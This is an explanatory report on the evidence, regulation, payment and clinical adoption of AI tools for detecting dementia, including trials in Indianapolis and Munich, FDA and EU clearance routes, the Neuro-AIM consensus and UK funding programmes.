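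Economic models of AI that reads dementia scans are hard to find. The nearest, *Economic value of AI-based MRI triage for Parkinson's disease* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025), covers South Korea and the United States. It evaluates software that checks MRI scans for the loss of a small feature called the swallow-tail sign. The research team included staff of Heuron, a Korean company. The estimates would not apply to dementia because the patients, scans and treatments are different.

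None of these models used records of what a health service spent after adopting an AI dementia test. Researchers have compared actual spending for the 5-Cog, a brief cognitive test without AI that comes with advice for the doctor on what to do next. *Cost-effectiveness of 5-Cog paradigm* (2025) reports higher total spending on patients who took the test than on a control group, but concludes that it is cost-effective. A test that leads doctors to order more investigations can be expected to raise spending at first, while any savings from earlier care would come later, if at all.

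### From accuracy to better lives

Researchers can evaluate a test in four steps. The first is whether it is accurate, which is the subject of most AI studies. The second is whether doctors make different decisions when they see the result, the third is whether patients get a correct diagnosis sooner, and the fourth is whether patients live better or longer. A test can succeed at one step and fail at the next. For example, a doctor may ignore an accurate score, or an earlier diagnosis may not lead to useful treatment or support.

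StateViewer's reader study falls between the first two steps because it did not follow what happened to patients. A German study, *Refer-MCI*, is designed to test the second step directly. Specialists at 27 practices will record their diagnosis and whether they would refer the patient, then see the results of a phone-based cognitive test and record both again. Memory clinics will then determine whether each patient has MCI due to Alzheimer's disease, so the researchers can tell whether any changes in the specialists' decisions were improvements.

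Amyloid PET can lead to an earlier diagnosis without being cost-effective. In a European trial, patients who had the scan learned the cause of their symptoms early. But when van Maurik, Altomare and colleagues (2025) compared costs and quality of life after six months in *Utility, Costs and Cost-Utility of Amyloid-PET in the Diagnostic Process*, each additional quality-adjusted life year cost €461,333. Six months is a short time to benefit from a diagnosis, and the team says the calculation will need repeating for patients who might receive amyloid drugs. Even so, an AI scan reader that only identifies the cause sooner could also cost too much for the health benefit it brings.

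In economic models, AI has been better value when doctors can effectively treat the condition it helps detect. *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* describes an algorithm that helps doctors choose whom to screen for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Its estimated cost was about £4,800 to £5,500 per QALY, well below the NHS threshold. Drugs can prevent many strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, but most people with dementia have no comparable treatment.

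Organised support after diagnosis may do more for patients than the current drugs. epocrates' *Combined dementia care model boosts value of lecanemab in early Alzheimer's* (2026) summarises an American model in which collaborative dementia care added 0.26 QALYs per person and saved about $48,000 compared with usual care. Adding lecanemab gained another 0.16 QALYs, at a cost of at least $218,000 per QALY. These figures are also modelled, but they suggest that the same test could be worth much more where dementia support is good.

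### A trial in nine Indianapolis clinics

*Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* (Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known randomised trial of AI for detecting dementia in primary care. The trial tested the Passive Digital Marker, an algorithm that looks for signs of dementia in a patient's existing health records rather than in any of the four kinds of data covered so far. It takes none of the patient's time. In earlier work it had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80%.

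The trial took place at nine publicly funded clinics in low-income neighbourhoods of Indianapolis. It covered 5,325 patients aged about 65 or over with no recorded dementia or MCI, 55% of whom were Black. The researchers randomly assigned three clinics to usual care, three to the algorithm alone, and three to the algorithm plus a ten-question survey that patients could complete online in under three minutes. If either tool gave a positive result, the doctor received a message explaining it and recommending referral to a memory clinic.

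| | Usual care | Algorithm | Algorithm and survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,724 | 1,300 | 2,301 |
| Had a diagnostic assessment | 29.0% | 27.8% | 36.7% |
| New diagnosis of dementia or MCI within a year | 12.4% | 10.3% | 15.4% |

The algorithm alone did not increase diagnoses. With the survey added, the odds of a new diagnosis were 31% higher than under usual care (95% confidence interval 5% to 64%). The diagnosis rate was 15.4%, compared with 12.4% under usual care, or roughly 31 extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients. That is an increase of about a quarter, although Boustani and colleagues describe it as one third.

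It is unclear what caused the increase, because only 21% of patients in the combined group completed the survey. In the published counts, 15.9% of the 1,825 patients who did not complete it received a diagnosis, compared with 13.7% of the 476 who did. For those 1,825, doctors had only the algorithm's result, as they did in the algorithm-only clinics, where 10.3% of patients received a diagnosis. The survey answers therefore cannot explain most of the difference between the combined and algorithm-only groups.

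Boustani and colleagues suggest that having the survey made doctors trust the algorithm more. They may be right, but the clinics may also have differed in other ways. Each group had only three clinics, and one of the algorithm-only clinics had just 27 eligible patients. The team estimated that differences between clinics explained less than 1% of the variation in diagnoses. However, even 1% would allow a typical clinic's diagnosis rate to be about three percentage points above or below average, which is as large as the apparent effect. The analysis accounted for patients being grouped in clinics, so chance is not an obvious explanation, but a trial with many more clinics would be more convincing.

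The trial shows that software can check thousands of records and deliver the results to doctors during ordinary care. Use of the alerts was poor at first, so the researchers retrained staff and changed the screen layout. Only 40% of older patients in the wider health system had an active account on the website used for the survey, so tests meant to be taken at home may also fail to reach many older people.

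Boustani and colleagues call their approach cost-effective and say it required no extra time or effort from clinical staff, but they report no costs. The combined group had about 77 more assessments per 1,000 patients than usual care, and those took someone's time. The trial also did not check whether the new diagnoses were correct or whether patients were better off, so it only partly reached the third step of the ladder.

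*Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High-Risk Patients in Primary Care* (Barnes, Karliner and colleagues, 2025) describes another trial of a records algorithm, eRADAR. The team invited high-risk patients in two American health systems to a "brain health" visit, but only about 30% attended. Roughly half of those who attended appeared to have undiagnosed dementia or MCI. Attendance was much lower among older, Black and Asian patients. The team has not yet reported whether the visits led to more diagnoses.

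### Trials of cognitive tests

There is some evidence that tablet tests change what doctors do. *Enhancing early detection of cognitive impairment in primary care with the TabCAT-BHA* (Bernstein, Tsoy and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when researchers introduced the University of California, San Francisco's tablet test at a family medicine clinic. The clinic had 21 doctors and other primary care providers and 2,733 eligible patients. Nearly all of the providers used the test, and their odds of diagnosing a cognitive disorder rose by 72%. The clinic's diagnosis rate stayed higher after the researchers withdrew their support. But the study was not randomised, so the training and attention that came with the project may account for some of the rise.

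A randomised trial of the same test involves 26 clinics. Nguyen, Langer-Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Early Learnings from a Stakeholder-Informed Pragmatic Trial of the TabCAT-Brain Health Assessment*, report 740 completed tests, with 80% of those patients classed as having a mild or major cognitive disorder. Nurses also ask a relative about the patient's daily life, order blood tests and scans, and help the family after the diagnosis. This may well be better care than a tablet alone could provide, but the trial will not show how much of any benefit to patients came from the tablet.

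A larger trial, Toolbox Detect, is testing MyCog, a tablet test that patients take by themselves, and will measure costs as well as detection. It had enrolled 31 clinics with 28,433 patients when *Leveraging the NIH Toolbox for Early Detection of Cognitive Impairment* (Young, 2025) described it. According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, the trial's main outcome counts a patient as "detected" after either a diagnosis or any cognitive test result that suggests impairment. Clinics that test more people will therefore detect more cases by definition, including false positives, so the rates of diagnosis and referral will be more informative.

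None of these tablet trials has yet reported whether patients lived better, stayed independent longer or planned their care sooner. The 2021 review of commercial MRI measurement tools found little such evidence for scans either.

CogScreen I, a trial described in *Adaptive pathways for multimodal community-based detection of cognitive impairment*, was designed to compare test results with diagnoses by GPs and memory clinics, but the researchers had to abandon the comparison because few GPs returned their forms and few patients received a referral. The trial recruited 473 people at senior centres and a dementia advice service in Munich, and more than 90% of them completed it. The researchers randomly assigned each site to a questionnaire alone, a questionnaire with the Cognigram test, or both plus a blood test. The GPs did not know that their patients were taking part until a letter arrived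 with the results, and some regarded the digital test as experimental. They had no training in using the results, and there was no agreed way to refer these patients or pay for the extra work.

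## From regulatory clearance to everyday use in clinics

To avoid the problems of the Munich trial and get clinics to use its test, a company needs a regulator's permission to sell it, support in guidelines, someone to pay for it, a connection to the clinic's computers, doctors who use the result, and a way to notice if the test gets worse. Good accuracy data are often enough to get the regulator's permission but rarely enough for the rest.

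### Permission to sell

In the United States, the FDA regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, and dementia products usually reach the market by one of two routes. The 510(k) route is for products that resemble one already on sale, known as the predicate. The company has to show that its product has the same intended use as the predicate and is as safe and effective, but it does not have to show that patients benefit. If the product is a program that measures the hippocampus, the company might compare the program's volumes with those calculated from outlines that experts drew by hand.

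The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The company has to show that the likely benefits outweigh the risks, usually with a clinical study, and the FDA then sets rules for the new class of device. Later companies with similar products can use that device as their predicate, so the first company has the harder task.

Under either route, permission covers a stated use, and for dementia products that use is often modest.

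| Product | Route | Permitted use in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroQuant | 510(k) | Labelling brain structures on MRI scans and measuring their volume |
| icobrain | 510(k) | Labelling and measuring brain structures |
| Cognivue, a computerised cognitive test | De Novo, 2015 | Helping to evaluate perception and memory in people aged 55 to 95 |
| BrainSee | De Novo, 2024 | Estimating the chance that someone with MCI that affects memory will develop Alzheimer's dementia within five years |

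None of these companies may sell its product as a stand-alone test for dementia. With NeuroQuant and icobrain, a doctor still has to interpret a small hippocampus. Under the FDA's rules for the class that began with Cognivue, a score indicates someone's current level of cognitive function, not whether they have a disease. Many later tests of this kind can go on sale without FDA review, as long as their makers don't claim that the tests diagnose a particular condition. BrainSee, which combines an MRI scan with cognitive scores, has the boldest permitted use of the four, but only for people already diagnosed with MCI.

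Descriptions of a clearance are sometimes broader than the clearance itself. Suleman and colleagues write that AIRAscore, another MRI program, obtained clearance in 2023 for measuring brain volumes and for "early AD detection". Clearance for detection is doubtful, because detecting a disease would be a new intended use, and the company could not rely on an older measuring program as its predicate.

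Clearance also doesn't show how well a product works on a clinic's own patients. *Diagnostic Performance of Automated MRI Volumetry by icobrain dm for Alzheimer's Disease* tested the dementia version of icobrain on 820 scans from ordinary practice at several centres, which makes its results more convincing than those of a study using research scans. A combination of brain volumes separated healthy people from those with Alzheimer's dementia with a sensitivity of 86%, a specificity of 83% and an AUC of 0.91. But more than half the scans came from people with MCI or subjective cognitive decline, and the software was less accurate at telling those groups apart.

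In the European Union, a company needs a CE mark to sell diagnostic software. For most such software, it must satisfy a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to check devices. The company must show that the software's measurements relate to the disease, that the software calculates them correctly and that the results are accurate in the intended patients. It usually does not need a trial showing that the software improves patients' health, because regulators can count accurate information as a benefit in itself. Great Britain has its own UKCA mark but also accepts CE-marked devices.

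The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI medical devices that need a notified body's approval, including checks on training data and arrangements for human oversight. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest.

Clearance is unlikely to be the main obstacle for measurement software. NeuroQuant has been on sale since 2007, yet in the European survey described earlier, only about 6% of centres regularly used any such program.

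### What guidelines recommend

Guideline panels want to know whether a test improves on what doctors already do. In 2020, the Canadian Consensus Conference on the Diagnosis and Treatment of Dementia advised against routine use of software to measure brain volumes until larger studies showed what it added. The later Oslo study of NeuroQuant provided mixed evidence, because the software did better than the radiologists but did not clearly help them.

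In England, NICE's 2018 dementia guideline recommends brief cognitive tests in primary care but advises against ruling out dementia only because someone has a normal score. A GP who followed this advice would still refer a patient with convincing symptoms after a normal result on an AI test. This limits the harm of a false negative, but the test will also prevent fewer referrals than would be expected from its accuracy.

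In 2024, eleven European scientific societies and a patient association agreed on a workflow for memory clinics, partly because clinics often chose biological tests for practical reasons rather than the patient's needs. Doctors first decide how impaired the patient is, then form a hypothesis about the cause and use it to choose a biological test. *AI-based staging, causal hypothesis and progression of subjects at risk* tested the TRACE4AD program on the first two steps. AI could clearly fit into the workflow, but this does not mean that the workflow recommends using it.

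European radiologists have also listed the imaging markers available for dementia, with the accuracy, evidence level and known problems of each (Castellano, Calloni and colleagues, 2025, in *Biomarkers Neuro-Dementia*). The first entry is a rating of brain shrinkage from 0 to 3 that radiologists make by eye. A hospital could use such a list to check whether a program measures a marker with good evidence behind it, though this would not show that the program itself works well.

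More specific advice is available for computerised cognitive tests. *Acceptable standards for clinic-based digital cognitive assessments* (2025) sets out what these tests should achieve, and reports that differences in their performance and intended use have caused confusion about their purpose. *Clinical implementation of digital cognitive assessments* (2026) advises US primary care staff on fitting supervised tests into their work. Both papers come from the Global CEO Initiative on Alzheimer's Disease, an industry-backed group. They cover tests taken in a clinic, so they offer little support for products that people use alone at home.

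Experts have gone further in backing AI for a different task, checking patients on amyloid drugs for side effects. These drugs can cause brain swelling and small bleeds, which doctors call amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA). In September 2026, a panel of neuroradiologists and Alzheimer's specialists supported conditional use of AI to help find ARIA, according to Imaging Technology News' *AI May Help Detect ARIA on MRI During Alzheimer's Therapy* (2026). NeuroQuant has had US clearance for measuring ARIA since 2024.

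This task has three advantages over diagnosis: the patients are already having the right scans, experts can check the software's findings against the images, and a finding can lead a doctor to pause the drug. Clinics still have to check that the software suits their scans. In *Lecanemab in practice*, researchers used icobrain dm to look for small bleeds, but its model was built mainly for a less sensitive type of MRI scan than the one the clinic preferred, and people had to correct the results by hand.

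### The Neuro-AIM consensus

No guideline had covered what AI scan tools for memory clinics should be like. In *From research to clinical practice*, Clarke, Huybrechts and colleagues (2025) set out to write one, called Neuro-AIM. *npj Digital Medicine* published the final version on 14 October 2026.

Researchers first searched for existing advice on AI in health care, according to Dementia Researcher's *AI Neuroimaging Tools for Memory Clinics* (2026). They found 18 guidelines and 12 policy or legal frameworks, of which five applied to brain imaging and none was specific to memory clinics.

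They then used the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of anonymous questionnaires and see the group's views between rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. The panel had 16 voting members: six clinicians, six academic researchers and four people from industry. The clinicians worked in neurology, neuroradiology and old age psychiatry. Two independent people ran the process, and a non-voting patient representative helped shape the questions.

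Fourteen members completed all three rounds and agreed on eight statements, which cover four themes:

- the purpose of the tools
- their quality, including how developers should test them
- how the tools should work with clinicians and memory clinics
- privacy and ethics

Six statements reached strong consensus (agreement above 70%) and two reached moderate consensus (50–69%). With 14 people voting, strong consensus needed only 10 votes and moderate consensus only seven, so up to half the panel may not have supported the two statements with moderate consensus.

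Including industry makes sense because companies would have to build tools that meet the statements, but companies also have an interest in how demanding they are. One member of the research team works for icometrix, which makes icobrain. The panel's three groups did not include health service managers or insurers, who decide whether to buy the tools, and cost is not among the four themes.

Clarke and colleagues say a key barrier is the lack of agreement on how to design and introduce these tools. A common standard could help developers avoid building tools that clinics do not need. It would probably help less with products that doctors can already buy but seldom use, because those products also lack clear evidence that they help patients.

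### Who pays

Regulators do not assess whether a test is worth its price, so a company has to convince each insurer or health service separately. In the United States, Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 or over, pays doctors the same amount for a visit to assess cognition and plan care whether they use a tablet or a paper test. Doctors can also bill separately for a test that a computer gives and scores automatically, but in recent years Medicare has paid only about $2 for it. A clinic that gave 500 such tests a year would receive about $1,000, which might not cover the cost of the software.

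Hospitals have had temporary billing codes for computer measurement of brain MRI scans since 2024. These codes let hospitals record the work and claim payment for it, but do not require insurers to pay.

Medicare can generally cover a screening test for people without symptoms only if Congress has authorised it or the US Preventive Services Task Force has recommended it. A bill before Congress in 2026 would let Medicare cover blood tests that screen for dementia. Its supporters say that without it, coverage could take many years even after FDA approval. The bill would not help companies that sell speech, walking or tablet tests.

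In England, the NHS has no separate national payment for each use of an AI dementia test, and a local service that wants to use such a test generally has to fund it. A memory clinic could lose money on a test that saves money overall, because the savings may go to others. In the economic model of the Integrated Cognitive Assessment, the tablet test made diagnosis slightly more expensive, and the saving came later, from cheaper dementia care. Part of that saving is in social care, which councils, patients and families largely pay for.

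Suleman and colleagues report that hospitals are reluctant to buy AI tools without billing codes or evidence of cost-effectiveness. That reluctance is reasonable, because no economic model has yet been based on what a service actually spent after adopting one of these tests.

### Getting a usable scan

Most programs that measure brain structures need a detailed three-dimensional MRI, so they can't help the many patients who have only a CT scan, which is quicker and easier to arrange. *Neuroimaging in a memory assessment service* describes a service in Gloucestershire whose 2010 guidelines made CT the usual choice because it was more available than MRI. MRI has become more common since then, but some patients still can't have one, for example because they have certain metal implants or can't lie still for long enough.

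Suppose 100 people attend a memory clinic, 40 have an MRI scan, and 30 of those scans include the detailed images the software needs. If the software fails on 8% of those 30, only about 28 of the 100 people get a result. The accuracy figure in the company's leaflet would not apply to the other 72, who may well be older and frailer than those who got a result.

More advanced methods are even harder to provide. *The application progress of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease* notes that the most precise models depend on expensive PET scanners, specialised MRI and powerful computers, which are difficult to install in primary care.

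The result also has to arrive in time. In the icobrain dm study, icobrain, a commercial program, took 15 to 30 minutes per scan and never failed. FreeSurfer, a widely used research program, took between 9 and 32 hours and failed on 67 of the 820 scans, or 8%. A radiologist could have icobrain's measurements while reading the scan, but would often have to wait until the next day for FreeSurfer's. Getting measurements sooner may matter more to a hospital than a slightly higher AUC.

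Suleman and colleagues explain that the software must connect to the hospital's image archive and electronic health record. Without those connections, someone has to upload each scan and copy the result back by hand, which takes time and can attach a result to the wrong patient. RetiSpec, the company developing a retinal test for amyloid, plans to add its software to a Topcon system that eye clinics use for their images, so staff would not need a separate program.

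Some clinics have brought research tools into patient care themselves. The Oxford Brain Health Clinic, set up in 2020, adapted the scan analysis that UK Biobank uses for its volunteers. According to *From Big Data to the Clinic* (2025), the team had to improve the quality checks and add measurements relevant to dementia, such as the volume of each brain lobe. The Mayo Clinic uses StateViewer with its own patients. Both institutions have specialists who understand the software and can question a strange result, but most hospitals would have to buy that expertise.

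### Unexplained scores and liability

Doctors may not use a score even when it reaches them. Suleman and colleagues summarise studies in which radiologists named distrust, lack of knowledge and fear of being replaced as barriers to using AI. Other health workers worried about their limited training. Radiologists also expected AI to reduce diagnostic errors and improve care, which they saw as a reason to adopt it, but they wanted evidence that it would help.

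Many of these tools do not explain their results. Across medicine as a whole, fewer than 8% of FDA-cleared AI tools provide an explanation, according to a figure that Suleman and colleagues cite. Developers of tools that read brain scans often add a coloured map highlighting the areas that influenced the result. The map can expose an obvious mistake, such as a model relying on the edge of the image, but a map centred on the hippocampus does not show that the diagnosis is right.

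A clearer explanation may not be enough to change doctors' behaviour either. NeuroQuant's percentile is easy to understand, yet the Oslo radiologists seem to have given it too little weight. Practice on local cases whose diagnosis is later confirmed might build more trust than a better explanation, because doctors could see when the software is right or wrong.

Doctors also have little information about how companies built their models. In *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models*, 27 experts, mostly from Portugal, rated 63 proposals for the ethical use of AI in health care. At least 80% of the experts agreed with 55 of the proposals. A proposal to publish information about the databases and statistical methods behind a model was among the eight that fell short. Eight of the experts worked for technology companies, which may have legitimate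 secrets to protect. But a hospital cannot judge whether a speech test suits its patients unless it knows whose speech the company used to build it.

Another concern is that radiologists could be blamed for either rejecting or following the software's results, a risk they avoid by not buying it. Suppose software puts the volume of a man's hippocampus in the third percentile, a radiologist judges the scan to be normal, and a memory clinic diagnoses dementia two years later. The software's report is still in his records, and his family may ask why the radiologist ignored it. If the man had been healthy and the radiologist had accepted the software's result, his family might have asked why a doctor had trusted a machine.

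A doctor who treats a volume measurement as a diagnosis is using the product for a purpose its maker is not permitted to claim, which makes it harder to blame the maker. The law on faulty programs is becoming clearer in Europe, where a new EU directive on liability for defective products explicitly includes software. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it does not settle how much a doctor should rely on a score.

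### Consent, voices and homes

Before using any AI test, a clinic needs to explain what it might reveal. Someone who agrees to a memory test may not expect a prediction of whether they will have dementia in five years, and Suleman and colleagues point out that clinics have not yet settled how to obtain consent and counsel people for such predictions. Consent is especially difficult in dementia because the person may have trouble understanding or remembering the explanation. A person who can consent when monitoring begins may also no longer be able to a year later, so getting consent only at the start is not enough.

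Voice recordings are hard to make anonymous because people can be identified by their voice and by what they say, even after their name is removed from the file. CognoSpeak, for example, asks people about their school and what they did at the weekend. A clinic could protect patients better by deleting the recording and keeping only measurements of features such as pauses and pronoun use, but then nobody could check a disputed result or test a new version of the software on the same speech.

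Home monitoring also records people who are not patients. A hallway sensor detects a visiting daughter as well as her father, and smart plugs can show when a carer arrives. The records could help a doctor but could also cause arguments about whether the father is safe to live alone. People need to know before monitoring starts who will see the data and whether they can switch the sensors off without losing care.

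Federated learning can reduce one privacy risk by keeping recordings and scans at the hospital that collected them. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data and sends only the model's adjusted numbers to a central computer, which combines them. Consent is still needed, and hospitals still have to protect the model because it can sometimes reveal information about the people in its training set.

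### Monitoring after the sale

Companies have to report serious harm and certain faults to regulators after a device goes on sale. This works well when a pump stops, but badly when a dementia test gradually becomes less accurate. If the test wrongly clears a patient, the mistake may go unnoticed for years, and the doctor who eventually makes the diagnosis may not know that the patient ever took the test.

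Software also changes more often than most devices. The icobrain dm study tested version 4.4.0, and its results may not apply to later versions. A company can agree with the FDA in advance which changes it may make to an AI product and how it will test them, so that it doesn't need a new clearance each time. This is sensible because companies might otherwise delay useful improvements. Clinics still need to know when the software has changed, especially if they are comparing one patient's results over several years.

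A clinic can do some monitoring itself by counting how many people the test flags each month. Suppose the clinic tests 100 people a month and the test usually flags 40. With chance variation alone, the monthly number would normally fall between about 30 and 50. If the test flags 55 people in the month after a scanner upgrade, staff should investigate before trusting further results.

Counting the people a test flags cannot detect every problem, because the test may miss more people with dementia while wrongly flagging more people without it, leaving the total unchanged. The clinic therefore also needs to fully assess a random sample of patients, including some whom the test cleared. This takes specialist time, which the test was meant to save. Few clinics are likely to do it unless the contract or the regulator requires it and someone pays for it.

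### Two British programmes

The UK government is trying to address several of these problems through the Dementia Challenge, which has up to £80 million. Nine technologies will be tested in the NHS, and only those shown to work will receive further money, according to UKRI. This is a better use of public money than funding nine more accuracy studies on old datasets. The results will depend on what counts as working. A test can shorten the wait for a diagnosis by leading clinicians to diagnose more people on less evidence, so the projects need to check that the diagnoses are correct.

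Dementia Community's *Nine technologies to be accelerated by investment from The Dementia Challenge* includes some that are not AI tests, such as blood tests and routine screening for sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. It also includes Minder, the home-monitoring platform.

A project from University College London and the UK Dementia Research Institute aims to shorten MRI scans from about 20 minutes to seven. If each patient also needs 10 minutes to get into and out of the scanner, a hospital could scan about seven people in two hours instead of four. This would help even if radiologists never used AI to read the images, and it would also produce more scans for AI programs to analyze. Developers would first have to test those programs on the faster scans, because differences in the images can affect the brain volumes the programs measure.

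The BRAINIAC hub, led by the University of Exeter, develops AI inside the clinics that will use it. According to Dementia Researcher, the hub has £20 million for six years of work, half from a public research council and half from industry, charities and the NHS. It will combine blood tests, scans, genetics, health records and digital cognitive tests from more than 1,700 patients at ten NHS sites across the UK. Its director, David Llewellyn, also worked on Neuro-AIM. People with dementia and carers will help design the tools, and the hub also plans to use federated learning and home assessments.

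Developing the tools with ordinary patients should avoid some of the problems of models built on research volunteers, because developers will have to deal with missing tests and awkward computer systems from the start. But accuracy in the ten clinics will not show how well the tools work elsewhere, and patient numbers are fairly small. Suppose researchers train a model at nine sites and test it at the tenth, which has 170 patients, half of them with dementia. If the model finds 85% of those with dementia, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 75% to 92%.

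The timetable is also tight. The first clinics should open in 2029, the deadline for the NHS's 18-week target, so BRAINIAC can contribute little to meeting it. If the six years of funding began with the announcement in November 2026, the clinics will have at most about four years before it ends. That is long enough to measure waiting times and changes in doctors' decisions, but short for checking whether the hub can meet its most ambitious aim, to flag people at risk before they have symptoms. Many of those who will develop dementia will not have done so by then.
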